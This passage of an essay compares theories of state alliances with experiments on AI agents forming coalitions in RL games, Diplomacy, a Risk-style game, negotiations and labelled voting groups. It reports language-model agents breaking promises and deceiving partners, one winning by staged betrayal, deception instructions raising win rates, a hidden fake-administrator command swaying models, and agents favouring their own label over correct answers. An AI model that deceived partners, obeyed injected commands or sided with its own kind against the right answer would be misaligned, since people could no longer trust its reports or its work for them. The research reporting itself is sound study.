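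Mark Haas replied, in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005), that ideology affects which states look threatening. Leaders expect a state with a very different ideology to become an enemy eventually, and they worry that its example will encourage their opponents at home. In the 1930s, many British Conservatives distrusted the Soviet Union too much to want it as an ally against Hitler, while the British left was much readier to work with it. Both groups faced the same balance of power and the same geography, so those factors can't explain the disagreement.

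The wartime alliance shows how far a threat can override ideology. In June 1941, Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Within three weeks, Britain had signed an agreement with Moscow to fight together, although Winston Churchill had been an outspoken enemy of communism for more than twenty years. (Moscow's previous partner, under the pact of August 1939, had been Nazi Germany.) The correlation measure used for Charles and Francis makes sense of this. The utilities are again invented:

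| Outcome | Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe is independent | 10 | 0 |
| Moscow controls Eastern Europe | 0 | 10 |
| Germany controls all of Europe | −20 | −20 |

The correlation is −1 with only the first two outcomes and 0.79 with the third included. Britain and the Soviet Union still disagreed just as much about the future of Eastern Europe, but a German victory was so much worse for both that their goals were close across the three outcomes. After Germany's defeat, the third outcome no longer mattered, and in 1949 Britain helped found NATO, an alliance against the Soviet Union.

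Walt's theory therefore conflicts with goal similarity less than it first appears. States that face a common threat agree, in a sense, about outcomes, though only temporarily. The evidence for Walt's theory counts against the idea that states ally because they have similar institutions or beliefs.

China and the Soviet Union had both, and signed a thirty-year alliance treaty in 1950. Moscow withdrew its technical advisers from China in 1960, and the two countries' troops fought on their border in 1969. In 1972, Mao received the American president in Beijing. Gartzke and Weisiger cite Mao and Yugoslavia's Tito as leaders who found cooperation with Moscow impossible despite their shared socialism.

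Walt's study of Arab nationalism suggests one reason. Some ideologies require all their followers to unite under a single leadership, so each government that shares the ideology threatens the independence of the others. Egypt and Syria merged in 1958 in the name of Arab unity, and Syria broke away three years later. Kings, by contrast, can all support monarchy without any of them having to step down. World communism was closer to the Arab case. Soviet leaders expected to lead the movement and Chinese leaders came to think that China should, which made them the same kind of rivals as Charles and Francis.

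Followers of Haas can read the split differently. By the late 1950s, Chinese and Soviet leaders disagreed about Stalin, economic development and whether communists could live in peace with capitalist states. On this reading, their ideologies diverged first, and then the alliance broke down. Both readings may be partly right, but a theory that counts the two countries as similar in 1950 and dissimilar in 1960 needs a measure of ideology that doesn't depend on knowing when they quarrelled.

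### Similar regimes, similar goals and the influence of allies

Regime type is a poor guide to what a state wants on a given issue. Britain and Iceland, both democracies and NATO members, sent ships to confront each other over fishing grounds several times between the 1950s and the 1970s. The United States and Saudi Arabia have cooperated on oil and security for decades despite having almost nothing in common politically. Culture is also a poor guide. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2006) found that states with similar cultures were no less prone to conflict than others, and if anything more so.

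To measure states' goals more directly, researchers often compare how two states vote in the United Nations or which allies they have. Comparing allies is close to circular as a way to explain alliances, because two members of NATO automatically have many allies in common.

Votes have a similar problem, because an alliance can change them. A weak state may vote with its protector to keep receiving aid, and allies may trade support on matters that only one of them cares about. The extreme case is Ukraine and Byelorussia, which had their own seats at the United Nations while they were part of the Soviet Union. That their votes matched Moscow's is not evidence that three governments had independently arrived at the same goals. In Liu and colleagues' model, countries are pulled toward their partners' actions, which is a milder form of the same effect.

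Alliances can even shape their members' regimes. Soviet troops were in much of Eastern Europe before communist governments took full control there, so the military tie preceded the political similarity. Douglas Gibler and Scott Wolford argued in 2006 that, similarly, states tended to become democratic after joining an alliance of democracies. Studies commonly use the previous year's regime to predict this year's outcome, but that does little to show which came first when an alliance has been reshaping its members for twenty years.

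### How far AI systems resemble states

Like states, AI systems in an open setting have no authority above them that can enforce every promise, and they may have to guess at others' intentions. The comparison is weaker in other respects.

A state that wants more partners like itself has to persuade other states to change, wait for them to change or conquer them, whereas copying an AI system takes only computing power. An isolated AI system could therefore produce its own allies, which no isolated democracy in 1820 could do. Whether the copies stayed allies would depend on their instructions, as it did for the three Claude agents that fought over one piece of software.

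AI coalitions could follow goals more closely than state alliances do if the systems can inspect each other's goals. Gartzke and Weisiger treat regime type as a cue that states use because they lack full information about one another's preferences. AI systems that could reliably test each other's goals would need such cues less, so the weak results for regime type would be poor evidence about their coalitions. If the tests were easy to cheat, the systems would be in the same position as states, or a worse one, because an operator can change a system's instructions faster than most countries change their regime.

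States also can't move, so a dangerous neighbour in 1900 was usually still next door in 1930. Distance shapes alliances in Lai and Reiter's data. AI software can move between data centres, although each data centre has a location and a government that can shut it down. An AI system's nearest rivals are whichever systems compete with it for the same chips, customers or permissions. Those rivals could change from month to month, and coalitions against a common threat might change just as fast.

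Defeat has rarely ended a state, at least in recent times. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 66 state deaths among 207 states between 1816 and 2000, few of them after 1945. West Germany joined NATO ten years after losing a world war to several of the alliance's members. For an AI system, defeat could be more final if the winner deletes it, or less final if a copy survives. Unless it is content to lose to a winner with the same goals, an agent that can't survive a single defeat has to put safety ahead of similar goals when it chooses partners. Walt's theory would then be a better guide to its alliances than the studies of regimes.

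Haas's argument applies least well to AI systems. It depends on leaders fearing that their own people will adopt a foreign ideology, and an AI system has no population to convert. The nearest equivalent may be an owner who sees a rival system doing better and switches to it.

Researchers can assign goals to AI systems at random and see which ones ally, something they can't do with states.

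## Alliances in multi-player games played by learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent starts out acting more or less at random, receives a number called a reward, and gradually does more of whatever raised it. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents do this in the same environment at once, so the best behaviour for each depends on what the others do, which changes as they learn. Over thousands or millions of games, the agents often settle into habits, though these may not be good for any of them. The experimenter sets each agent's goal by choosing its rewards.

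Much of the early work on alliances between learning agents dates from 2020, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published three studies and OpenAI published a fourth. The agents were neural networks that were tiny by current standards and couldn't use language. The studies are still useful because they show what agents learn from reward alone.

### Alliances that selfish learners miss

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) trained three agents on a game called Gifting. Each player starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, it must give one of them to another player or throw it away. The player with the most chips at the end wins 1 point, split equally if there is a tie. If everyone throws their chips away, all three tie and get 1/3 each. If two players give all their chips to each other, they get 1/2 each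 and the third gets nothing.

The agents learned to throw away all their chips. An alliance is hard to sustain in this game because the partner that gives last can throw away its final chip instead of giving it, and win the whole point by five chips to four. The other partner then has no reason to give its own last chip, and the same problem applies to every earlier gift. Learning agents find by trial and error, rather than by reasoning, that gifts mostly help a competitor.

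When Hughes and colleagues replaced the second agent with a program that copied whatever the first one did, the first agent learned to give, and the pair shut out the third. So an agent could learn to be a good ally to a reliable partner, even though two learning agents didn't become reliable partners for each other.

The researchers then let agents sign contracts. On each turn, an agent could name a partner and an action for each of them to take. If two offers matched, the program forced both agents to carry them out. When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, those two regularly tied for first place and left the third with nothing. When all three could sign, their rewards fluctuated during training as they competed for a place in the winning pair.

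Contracts also worked when the only penalty for breaking one was the loss of a point, though agents gave away fewer chips. In this version, agents that still acted at random early in training broke most of their contracts, so they soon learned never to sign any. The researchers had to force some signatures until the agents learned to honor them.

Such missed alliances may be common. In 54% of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games, one player could adopt a fixed strategy under which the other two would do better by cooperating, but greed or fear would discourage them from doing so. In one game, for example, a player loses if its choice differs from that of the other two. If one player never changes its choice, the others can both choose the opposite and get 1/2 each. Instead, they usually learned to copy the fixed player and got 1/3 each.

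Each player in Gifting wants the same point for itself, so every pair's goals are equally far apart and goal similarity can't explain who joins whom. Most games that researchers use to study alliances have this feature, so their results provide a lot of evidence about position, threat and trust but little about shared goals.

### Shares that follow bargaining position

Contracts are also binding in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), but the players differ in strength. Each of five agents has a weight, and a team needs a total weight of at least 15 to win a prize. A randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a way to divide the prize. If every member accepts, the game ends. If anyone refuses, either another agent makes a proposal or the game ends and nobody gets anything.

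The researchers compared the agents' winnings with the *Shapley value*, a standard measure of bargaining power. Imagine that the agents join a team one by one in random order. The agent whose arrival brings the total to 15 is *pivotal*, and an agent's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. For agents with weights from 5 to 9, which the study uses as an illustration, the values work out as follows:

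| Weight | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total weight | 14% | 17% | 20% | 23% | 26% |
| Others it can win with as a pair | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 7% | 15% | 23% | 23% | 32% |

The agents with weights 7 and 8 have the same value because either can replace the other in any team. The agent with weight 5 has half the power its weight suggests because it is useful only in teams of three or more.

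After 500,000 practice games, the agents' average winnings closely matched their Shapley values, although nobody had programmed the agents to divide the prize that way. This was also true when the agents moved around a grid and formed teams by standing in the same area. When a hand-written negotiating program replaced one agent, it won about two percentage points less of the prize.

Selfish learners can therefore form teams when agreements are binding, and each agent's share depends on how easily the others can do without it. Parliamentary coalitions follow the same logic, which is why the party with the most votes may end up in opposition. If these agents had also cared about what the team did with its prize, they might have accepted a smaller share to join a partner with similar goals, but the experiment did not include such preferences.

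### Agents that share one another's rewards

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) randomly divided agents into groups before each training game and gave each agent a reward that included a random share of what the others in its group earned. The agents saw only noisy versions of these shares. An agent that couldn't tell from them who its teammates were had to judge by how the others behaved.

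Baker then tested the agents in games with no shared rewards and no uncertainty. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated with each other and punished a program that always refused to cooperate, while agents trained with purely selfish rewards never cooperated. The uncertainty during training mattered, since agents that trained with equally shared rewards and knew exactly who shared with whom never learned to reciprocate help.

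Another test used five players. In each round, each player picks another player or sits out. Two players that pick each other get 2 each. A player whose pick isn't returned loses 2, and the player it picked gains 1. Suppose A and B are partners, and A switches to C, which picks A in return. If B still picks A, A gets 3 for that round instead of 2, and B loses 2. Selfish learners formed no pairs and earned nothing. Baker's agents formed pairs, many of which lasted for nearly the whole game despite the temptation to switch.

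In the most elaborate game, three agents in a simulated physical world had to eat to survive, but there was only enough food for two. They could attack one another, and an agent that died came back after a delay. Among selfish agents, deaths were spread fairly evenly. Among Baker's agents, up to 90% of the deaths in a game fell on one agent, because the other two had teamed up and mostly kept it away from the food.

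None of the three agents was rewarded for the others' success during this test, so the two allies were no closer in their goals than any other pair. They seem to have kept habits from when some agents did share their interests. If the same happens with more capable systems, agents might form exclusive coalitions because of how they were once rewarded, even after their goals have changed. The evidence is preliminary. The agents needed millions of games to learn the behaviour, and they still controlled the food less well than a pair that had always been on the same team.

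Baker's training games contain almost everything needed to test whether similar goals lead to coalitions, since the overlap between agents' rewards varies from pair to pair. Baker removed this overlap during evaluation to show that the agents would cooperate without it. An experimenter could instead keep it and record whether agents team up with those whose rewards overlap most with their own.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, kept the differences between agents but didn't let them choose partners. Each agent had a *social value orientation*, an angle that set its target for dividing rewards between itself and the others. At 0°, the target was for the reward to go to the agent itself. At 45°, it was for the others to earn, on average, as much as the agent, and at 90°, for the reward to go to the others.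 The further the actual division was from this target, the more the program subtracted from the agent's reward.

The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew groups of five at random to play two apple-picking games. In one, a patch of trees dies if the group picks it bare. In the other, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. In some populations, every agent had the same angle (0°, 45° or 90°), while in others the angles were mixed. The median reward was higher in the mixed populations, at 27.8 compared with 15.8 in the first game and 14.4 compared with 4.2 in the second.

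The mixed and uniform populations also differed in average generosity, so diversity may not explain why the mixed ones did better. The only average they shared was 45°. At that level, mixed populations earned a total of 764 in the first game and uniform ones 666, a small difference given how much the results varied between populations. In the second game, both earned almost nothing. The mixed populations that did best in both games averaged 75°, and no uniform population had that angle.

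In the first game, the uniform populations at 90° earned more in total than any other population, but nearly all of the reward went to a few agents. Most agents did the work, and a minority specialised in eating the apples. Even if everyone wants the reward to go to someone else, someone has to accept it. Two altruists with one apple have conflicting goals, much as Charles and Francis did, except that each wants the other to have it.

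*Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp et al., 2022), an overview of the DeepMind team's work, suggests that evolution might favour mixed populations because they perform so well. A follow-up, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo et al., 2023), found that mixed orientations produced varied behaviour in a wider range of games. Agents that had learned to respond to this variety also coped better with unfamiliar partners in some of these games. Agents trained this way would have less reason to avoid partners unlike themselves, though neither study tested whether they would seek them out.

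### Language models playing Diplomacy

Agents that can talk can make promises, so they don't need a special channel for contracts. Researchers have long used the board game Diplomacy to study how well players keep their promises. Seven players each control a European power and compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn, they exchange messages, often in private, and then submit their orders at the same time. Units can support one another's attacks, which makes allies valuable, but no rule enforces a promise.

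In 2022, Meta's Cicero reached human-level play with a language model trained for the game and a separate planning program. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play without such training. They had two copies of GPT-4o identify the promises that four models made while playing as France, eight games each, and check whether the next orders kept them. The table gives the share of promises that each model broke:

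| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

All four models were much better at keeping promises to leave other players alone than promises to help them. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models broke the promises that would most have limited their freedom. Incompetence probably explains part of the pattern too, because a player can stay neutral by doing nothing but needs a valid order to support an ally. Models without special training often got support orders wrong, and the count of broken promises included those that a model failed to act on.

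The models broke more promises to their immediate neighbours, which are the most useful allies early in the game and the main obstacles later. With one exception, the more supply centres a model held, the more hostile it considered the other powers. Walt counted power and nearness among the main sources of threat between states, and both seem to matter in Diplomacy too, where all the players have the same goal.

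OpenAI's o3 was unusual in keeping good relations even after it had built a large army. It beat Kimi K2 by a clear 3.1 points when players couldn't send messages. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues think o3's friendships may have made it reluctant to take land from its allies. If so, an alliance can restrain a strong member even when the members don't share a goal.

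Some models in these games were easily persuaded to become friendlier. In another experiment, every other power began as an enemy of Turkey, and the model playing Turkey had one round of messages to improve relations. Mistral Small played all the other powers. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than reason or appeals to fairness. A fake administrator's command hidden in a message shifted the other powers' attitudes more than twice as far as the next best method. None of these messages changed how dangerous Turkey was, so a coalition of models this gullible would be weak evidence of its members' goals.

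### A conquest game with secret objectives

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a game based on Risk in which players have different objectives. Four players fight over a map with one region in each corner, and each is secretly assigned two diagonally opposite regions to conquer. The first to succeed wins. Players can see only their own territories and those next to them. Once per turn, a player can open a private negotiation, but the rules don't enforce any deals. Players can also send troops to help an opponent.

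A square has only two diagonals, so any two players have either exactly the same target regions or none in common. As in the Milan problem, players with the same targets are the worst partners, because each must take everything it needs from the other. Two players with different targets can help each other for most of the game, although only one can win.

O'Neill and colleagues didn't report whether players with different targets allied more often, which would have been a direct test. A player can hide its objective. In one game, Yellow concealed from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue betrayed Yellow midway through the game. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, used Blue's support for several more turns, and then betrayed Blue to win.

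The researchers ran more than 1,100 games with six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and had people play in 82 of them. The agents kept about 70% of their agreements and people about 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. According to their private notes, the agents deceived the other side in about a fifth of their negotiations.

Alliances were clearly useful. Agents that could negotiate won 22.2% of games, compared with 12.3% for those that couldn't. Agents instructed to stick to one partner won 16.7%, although the drop from 22.2% could be chance. The instruction probably didn't help them win, but it made them more reliable partners without changing their goals. They kept 77% of their agreements and deceived in only 7% of negotiations.

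An instruction to deceive when necessary raised the win rate to 32.7%. The opponents were mostly agreeable language models, which reached a deal in 94% of negotiations, so deception might help less against warier players. Still, if developers or users select agents by how often they win such games, they may get agents that abandon alliances that are no longer useful.

The agents' relationships were still somewhat steadier than people's. O'Neill and colleagues measured how much each player's negotiating partners differed from the opponents it attacked, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The agents scored 0.93 and people scored 0.85, so people were more willing to bargain with an opponent and attack it in the same game. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, scored 0.84, which suggests that this flexibility comes with skill at the game and isn't unique to people.

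### Working around a party that wants no deal

The players in these games compete for a single prize. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) instead studies negotiations in which most parties could gain together. Five parties negotiate five issues in a project, such as its budget and location, each with four options. Four of the five must vote for a deal. Each party privately scores the options and prefers no deal to one that scores below its minimum. Four parties want an agreement, though on different terms, and the fifth secretly wants the talks to fail.

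The same parties met in 20 negotiations in a row. After each one, every agent rated its trust in the others between 0 and 1, and it carried only these ratings into the next. The main setting had two stubborn parties and two flexible ones besides the saboteur. By the fifth negotiation, the agents gave the saboteur their lowest rating in at least 82% of assessments.

Knowing who the saboteur was didn't help much by itself. Every negotiation had at least one deal that the four honest parties could have accepted without the saboteur's vote, yet they often failed to agree on one. In a typical failure, one honest party voted no because it was holding out for better terms, and the saboteur also voted no. The honest party usually knew who the saboteur was but rarely noticed that the saboteur's opposition made its own vote decisive.

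The agents reached agreement significantly more often only when the researchers also told them how to use their ratings. In a setting with one stubborn party and three flexible ones, this raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 45.5% to 68.5% for agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast. The same advice with random ratings produced no significant improvement, so the agents needed both the information and the advice.

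Trust also changed the coalitions the agents tried to build. Without ratings, at most 13% of the proposals the researchers examined were designed to pass without a particular party's vote. With ratings and advice, 41% to 52% were. The honest parties had stopped counting on the saboteur's vote and were looking for four votes among themselves.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a coalition based on goals. The excluded party wanted something the others didn't, and they worked this out from its behaviour. But the parties were divided by whether they wanted any agreement at all. The four honest parties were on the same side despite their conflicting priorities, because each preferred many possible deals to none.

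The method could also exclude the wrong party, because a party that holds out for better terms looks much like one that wants the talks to fail. When agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash scored one another with a fixed set of behavioural measures, most of their votes on proposals from parties they distrusted were on proposals from honest but stubborn negotiators.

In some runs, the agents chose their own criteria for trust. They gave about three-quarters of the weight to whether a party acted consistently with its stated priorities and whether it was willing to compromise. A party could do well on both even if its priorities were very different from those of the agent judging it.

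## Group labels and favouritism among language-model agents

If language-model agents with identical goals split into groups when only a label differs, some AI coalitions will form for reasons unrelated to goals. An observer could then easily mistake them for coalitions based on shared goals.

Psychologists have used *minimal-group* experiments since about 1970 to study *in-group favouritism*, which is giving more to members of one's own group than to equally deserving outsiders. In the classic experiment, the experimenter randomly assigns people to groups with names such as A and B, then asks each person to divide something between a member of one group and a member of the other. Participants often give more to their own group, even though the groups mean nothing and they know nothing else about the recipients. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes this experiment and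 applies the method to AI agents' bias against people.

Language models write as if they had a similar bias, probably because their training text has it. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) compared sentences that models and people wrote about "us" and "them". Solidarity with the in-group matched the human average in 44 models, and hostility toward outsiders matched it in 42. Training models to follow instructions reduced the hostility but not the solidarity. But a model that writes warmly about "us" won't necessarily favour its own group when it works with others.

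### Electing a leader and removing a member

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had 9, 12 or 25 agents play two games. The agents ran on small open-weight models from up to five families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. In each round, every agent cast a vote and sent a message to two others of its choice.

In Leader Election, the group succeeded if one candidate won at least three-quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, agents voted to remove one another, and each removal required about two-thirds of the votes. The group succeeded if it shrank to the size of its smallest model family in time, for example from twelve agents to three. No agent earned anything by helping its own model family.

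The researchers varied what the agents saw beside each name: nothing, the agent's true model family, a shuffled family name or a colour. They then measured how often agents voted the same way as those who had messaged them. For example, if A messages B in five rounds and B's next vote matches A's in four of them, that adds 4 to the strength of their link. An algorithm sorts agents with strong links into communities, and a score called *adjusted mutual information* compares those communities with the labels. The score is about 0 if the labels predict the communities no better than chance, and 1 if the two match exactly.

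The table shows the range of scores across three group sizes, each with equal and unequal families:

| What agents saw | What the score compares communities with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True families | True families | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled families | Labels shown | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |
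| Shuffled families | True families | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.29 |

All 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names produced factions that matched the labels, and none of the 12 without labels did. Each experiment consisted of 50 runs and counted as factional only if agents also agreed more with others that had the same label.

Shuffling the names separates the effect of the label from the effect of the model. Agents formed factions according to the names they saw, largely regardless of the models they ran on. The highest scores in the last row come from groups of nine with model families of unequal size. In those groups, the shuffling rule gave every member of one family the same false name, so dividing the agents by name overlapped with dividing them by model.

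Colour labels also produced factions in every setting, so the agents could form them without having heard anything good or bad about a rival company's models. In Exclusion, shuffled colours divided the agents more sharply than shuffled family names did.

The agents rarely noticed that a label was false. When the researchers gave models a false family name and asked which family they belonged to, they gave the false name in 78% of answers and the true one in 11%. In one election, a Qwen model labelled as a GPT model changed its vote because "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence".

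The labels also made the groups less effective. On average, groups with true labels took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The smallest drop was from 100% to 96%, for nine agents electing a leader, and the largest was from 82.5% to 50%, for twelve agents playing Exclusion. The success averages leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, where 8% of the unlabelled groups and none of the labelled ones succeeded.

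The agents' goals may not have been quite identical, however. The Exclusion prompt told each agent "You WIN" if few enough agents remained, but didn't specify whether removed agents would also win. An agent could reasonably have taken this for a contest to survive, with room for one family among the survivors. In Leader Election, the winner would speak to humans for the group and pass on their orders, so agents might have cared who won. Both games gave agents some reason to want allies, and a shared label is an easy way to choose them, even though neither game gave agents a reason to prefer their own label.

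A third experiment avoids most of this problem. Groups of nine or twelve agents answered graduate-level science questions by electing a representative, whose answer became the group's. Factions still followed the labels, with scores of 0.17 to 0.40. Accuracy fell from 82% without labels to 75% with them in groups of nine, and from 72% to 64% in groups of twelve.

In one run, a Qwen agent had the correct answer, B, but voted for another Qwen agent that had chosen C, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. In the next round, after hearing from two Qwen agents that favoured C, it switched to C. The group elected the agent that the first agent had voted for and gave the wrong answer.

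### Favouritism when giving has a price

Chen (2026) argues in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that labels matter much less than such results suggest. The study tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. In the main experiments, eight agents ran on the same model, and each belonged to one of two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and received a log of what it and its partners had done. It then made a series of one-off decisions.

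Chen used two versions of the task. In the free version, the agent had to give away all ten points, so it lost nothing by being generous. In the costly version, it could keep as many as it liked. The *label effect* is how many more points the agent gave to its own group than to the other when it saw the labels but no log, minus the same difference when it saw no labels. The *history effect* is how much the log added to that.

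| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.55 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect of more than 3 points in the free version. Their median effect was about 6 points in that version and about 2 in the costly version. Small changes in wording also mattered. When Chen deleted the sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way, the share of decisions that gave all ten points to one side fell from over half to a quarter.

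Part of this drop occurs because an agent that keeps points has fewer left to divide unequally. In one test, agents kept about four points and had a label effect of about 2.6. If they gave away the other six, they split them roughly 4.3 to 1.7, so their own group still received about 70% of what they gave. The history effect is inflated for the same reason, since most models kept far fewer points once they had seen a log and so had more to divide. Letting agents keep points clearly weakens the effect of a label, but by less than it appears from the raw figures.

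By contrast, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided their points almost evenly from the start, whether or not giving meant a loss to themselves. Astra did so in 590 of its 592 decisions.

### Copying the group and judging the individual

To find out what agents took from the log, Chen replaced the real one with invented histories. In one, each group favoured itself. In another, everyone divided points evenly, and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other side. A fourth set an individual's behaviour against the group's: each group favoured itself, but this particular insider had been stingy to the agent and this particular outsider had been generous. The table shows how many more points the agent then gave to the insider than to the outsider:

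| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone divides evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All the models gave more to the other group after seeing their own group do so. An agent with a fixed loyalty to its label wouldn't do that, so Chen concludes that favouritism comes from copying what the group does. An individual's record could also matter more than its group membership. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy insider, while the four smallest favoured the insider.

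Astra agents can copy favouritism, even though they split evenly in live games. In those games they began with even splits, so they saw only even splits to copy. When shown an invented history of favouritism, they favoured their own group by 5.6 points. A population of Astra agents could therefore stay even-handed while its members saw only one another, then start favouring their own group after meeting agents that already did so. Opus barely copied favouritism toward its own group but did copy generosity toward the other.

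A shared history also made agents reluctant to leave their groups and less generous to newcomers. After ten rounds, Chen offered agents a free move to another group, sometimes a much richer one. No agents accepted on eight of the fifteen OpenAI models, and at most 10% accepted on six others. In most of the stronger models, agents gave about nine points to an established member of their group and one to a newcomer. But this loyalty depended on good treatment. When two members of an agent's group turned on it and the rest went along, over 90% of agents on 14 of the 15 models gave up three of their ten points to leave.

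Agents in these societies favoured members of their own group, gave newcomers little and rarely left, which is much of what one would expect from an exclusive bloc. But their goals were no more similar within groups than between them.

It is less certain how far this holds for other models and prompts. The Claude tests were smaller than the OpenAI ones, and Chen didn't test the most capable Claude model. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini, but the nine stronger OpenAI models that showed the effect did so under every wording.

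### Siding with the group against the right answer

There is no correct way to divide points, so an agent that favours its own group when dividing them is not making a factual error. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would also accept a false answer from someone like themselves. The researchers gave an agent a short description of a person to play, such as a software engineer who values logic. The agent then saw a multiple-choice question and two conflicting answers, one from a peer with a similar description and one from a peer with a different one.

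On a set of difficult questions, GPT-4o was right 52.8% of the time when both peers were wrong and their descriptions were as far apart as possible. A correct answer from the dissimilar peer raised this to 58.0%, while one from the similar peer raised it to 87.0%. The bias toward the similar peer was stronger on subjects the model found harder. Hiding the descriptions nearly eliminated it, and telling the model to ignore who was speaking reduced it considerably.

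These groups weren't arbitrary, though. In the study's example, the software engineer hears from a data scientist and an artist. On many technical questions, even a non-engineer would have good reason to trust the data scientist more. The agents also had to answer without reasoning first. And an agent that trusts a similar peer might not want to work with it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose partners by personality, it picked the candidate who shared its own personality less often than chance would predict.

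*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) used labels that carried no such information. Each of 12 open-weight models saw seven peers give the same wrong answer. With no group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' in 13.3% of trials. This rose to 16.4% when the peers had the model's own colour label and fell to 4.2% when they had the other colour. The labels therefore did more to make models reject outsiders than to make them follow insiders. Labels for model families had a similar but weaker effect.

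Averaged over three kinds of label, the models followed their own group's wrong answer more often when one member of the other group gave the right answer (21.4% of the time) than when the wrong answer was unanimous (16.7%). Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of these effects. A small difference remained with colour labels, where models followed their own group in 8.0% of trials and the other group in 4.8%.

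### Whether the two main studies conflict

Del Giudice and colleagues conclude that a label alone can divide a group, while Chen concludes that labels do little once agents must give something up to favour their own group. These conclusions can largely be reconciled, because voting for a candidate with one's own label took nothing from the voter in Leader Election or Exclusion. That makes the games closer to the version of Chen's task in which favouritism required no sacrifice, where labels also had large effects. Factions did lower the whole group's chance of success, but an agent could easily have missed how its own vote contributed to that.

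The voting games also used small models, much weaker than the three that ignored labels in Chen's free task. Strength alone doesn't explain the difference in results, because among the older OpenAI models the larger ones often had bigger label effects than the smallest. But nobody has yet run Leader Election with a group of Astra or Opus agents, and they might well elect a leader without forming factions.

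Earlier votes may also have influenced later ones in the voting games, because agents learned from messages how others had voted. If agents slightly favoured their own label in the first round, they could have copied that pattern in the second. The score combines all the rounds, so comparing first-round votes with later ones would help separate the effect of the label from the effect of earlier votes.

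The results on reasoning seem to conflict as well. The agents in Leader Election sometimes wrote thousands of characters of reasoning before they voted, and still split. The results probably differ because reasoning helps when there is a right answer to find. When no candidate is better than another, agents can't discover by reasoning that preferring their own label is a mistake, and they may just find arguments for it.

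An experiment could combine the two designs. Twelve agents with shuffled labels would elect a leader. In half of the runs, agents would lose two points for voting for a candidate with their own label, and in the other half no vote would lose them points. Before the first vote, agents would read one of two invented logs of an earlier election, in which voters chose candidates with either their own label or a different one. Testing all four combinations with both small open-weight models and the strongest available models would give eight conditions.

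If labels drive the factions, agents should support their own label in the first round, whatever the log shows and even when they lose points by doing so. If Chen is right, their votes should depend on what the log shows, and the strongest models should split into factions only after reading about a divided election. Giving the agents goals that cut across the labels would show whether they choose allies by label or by goal.

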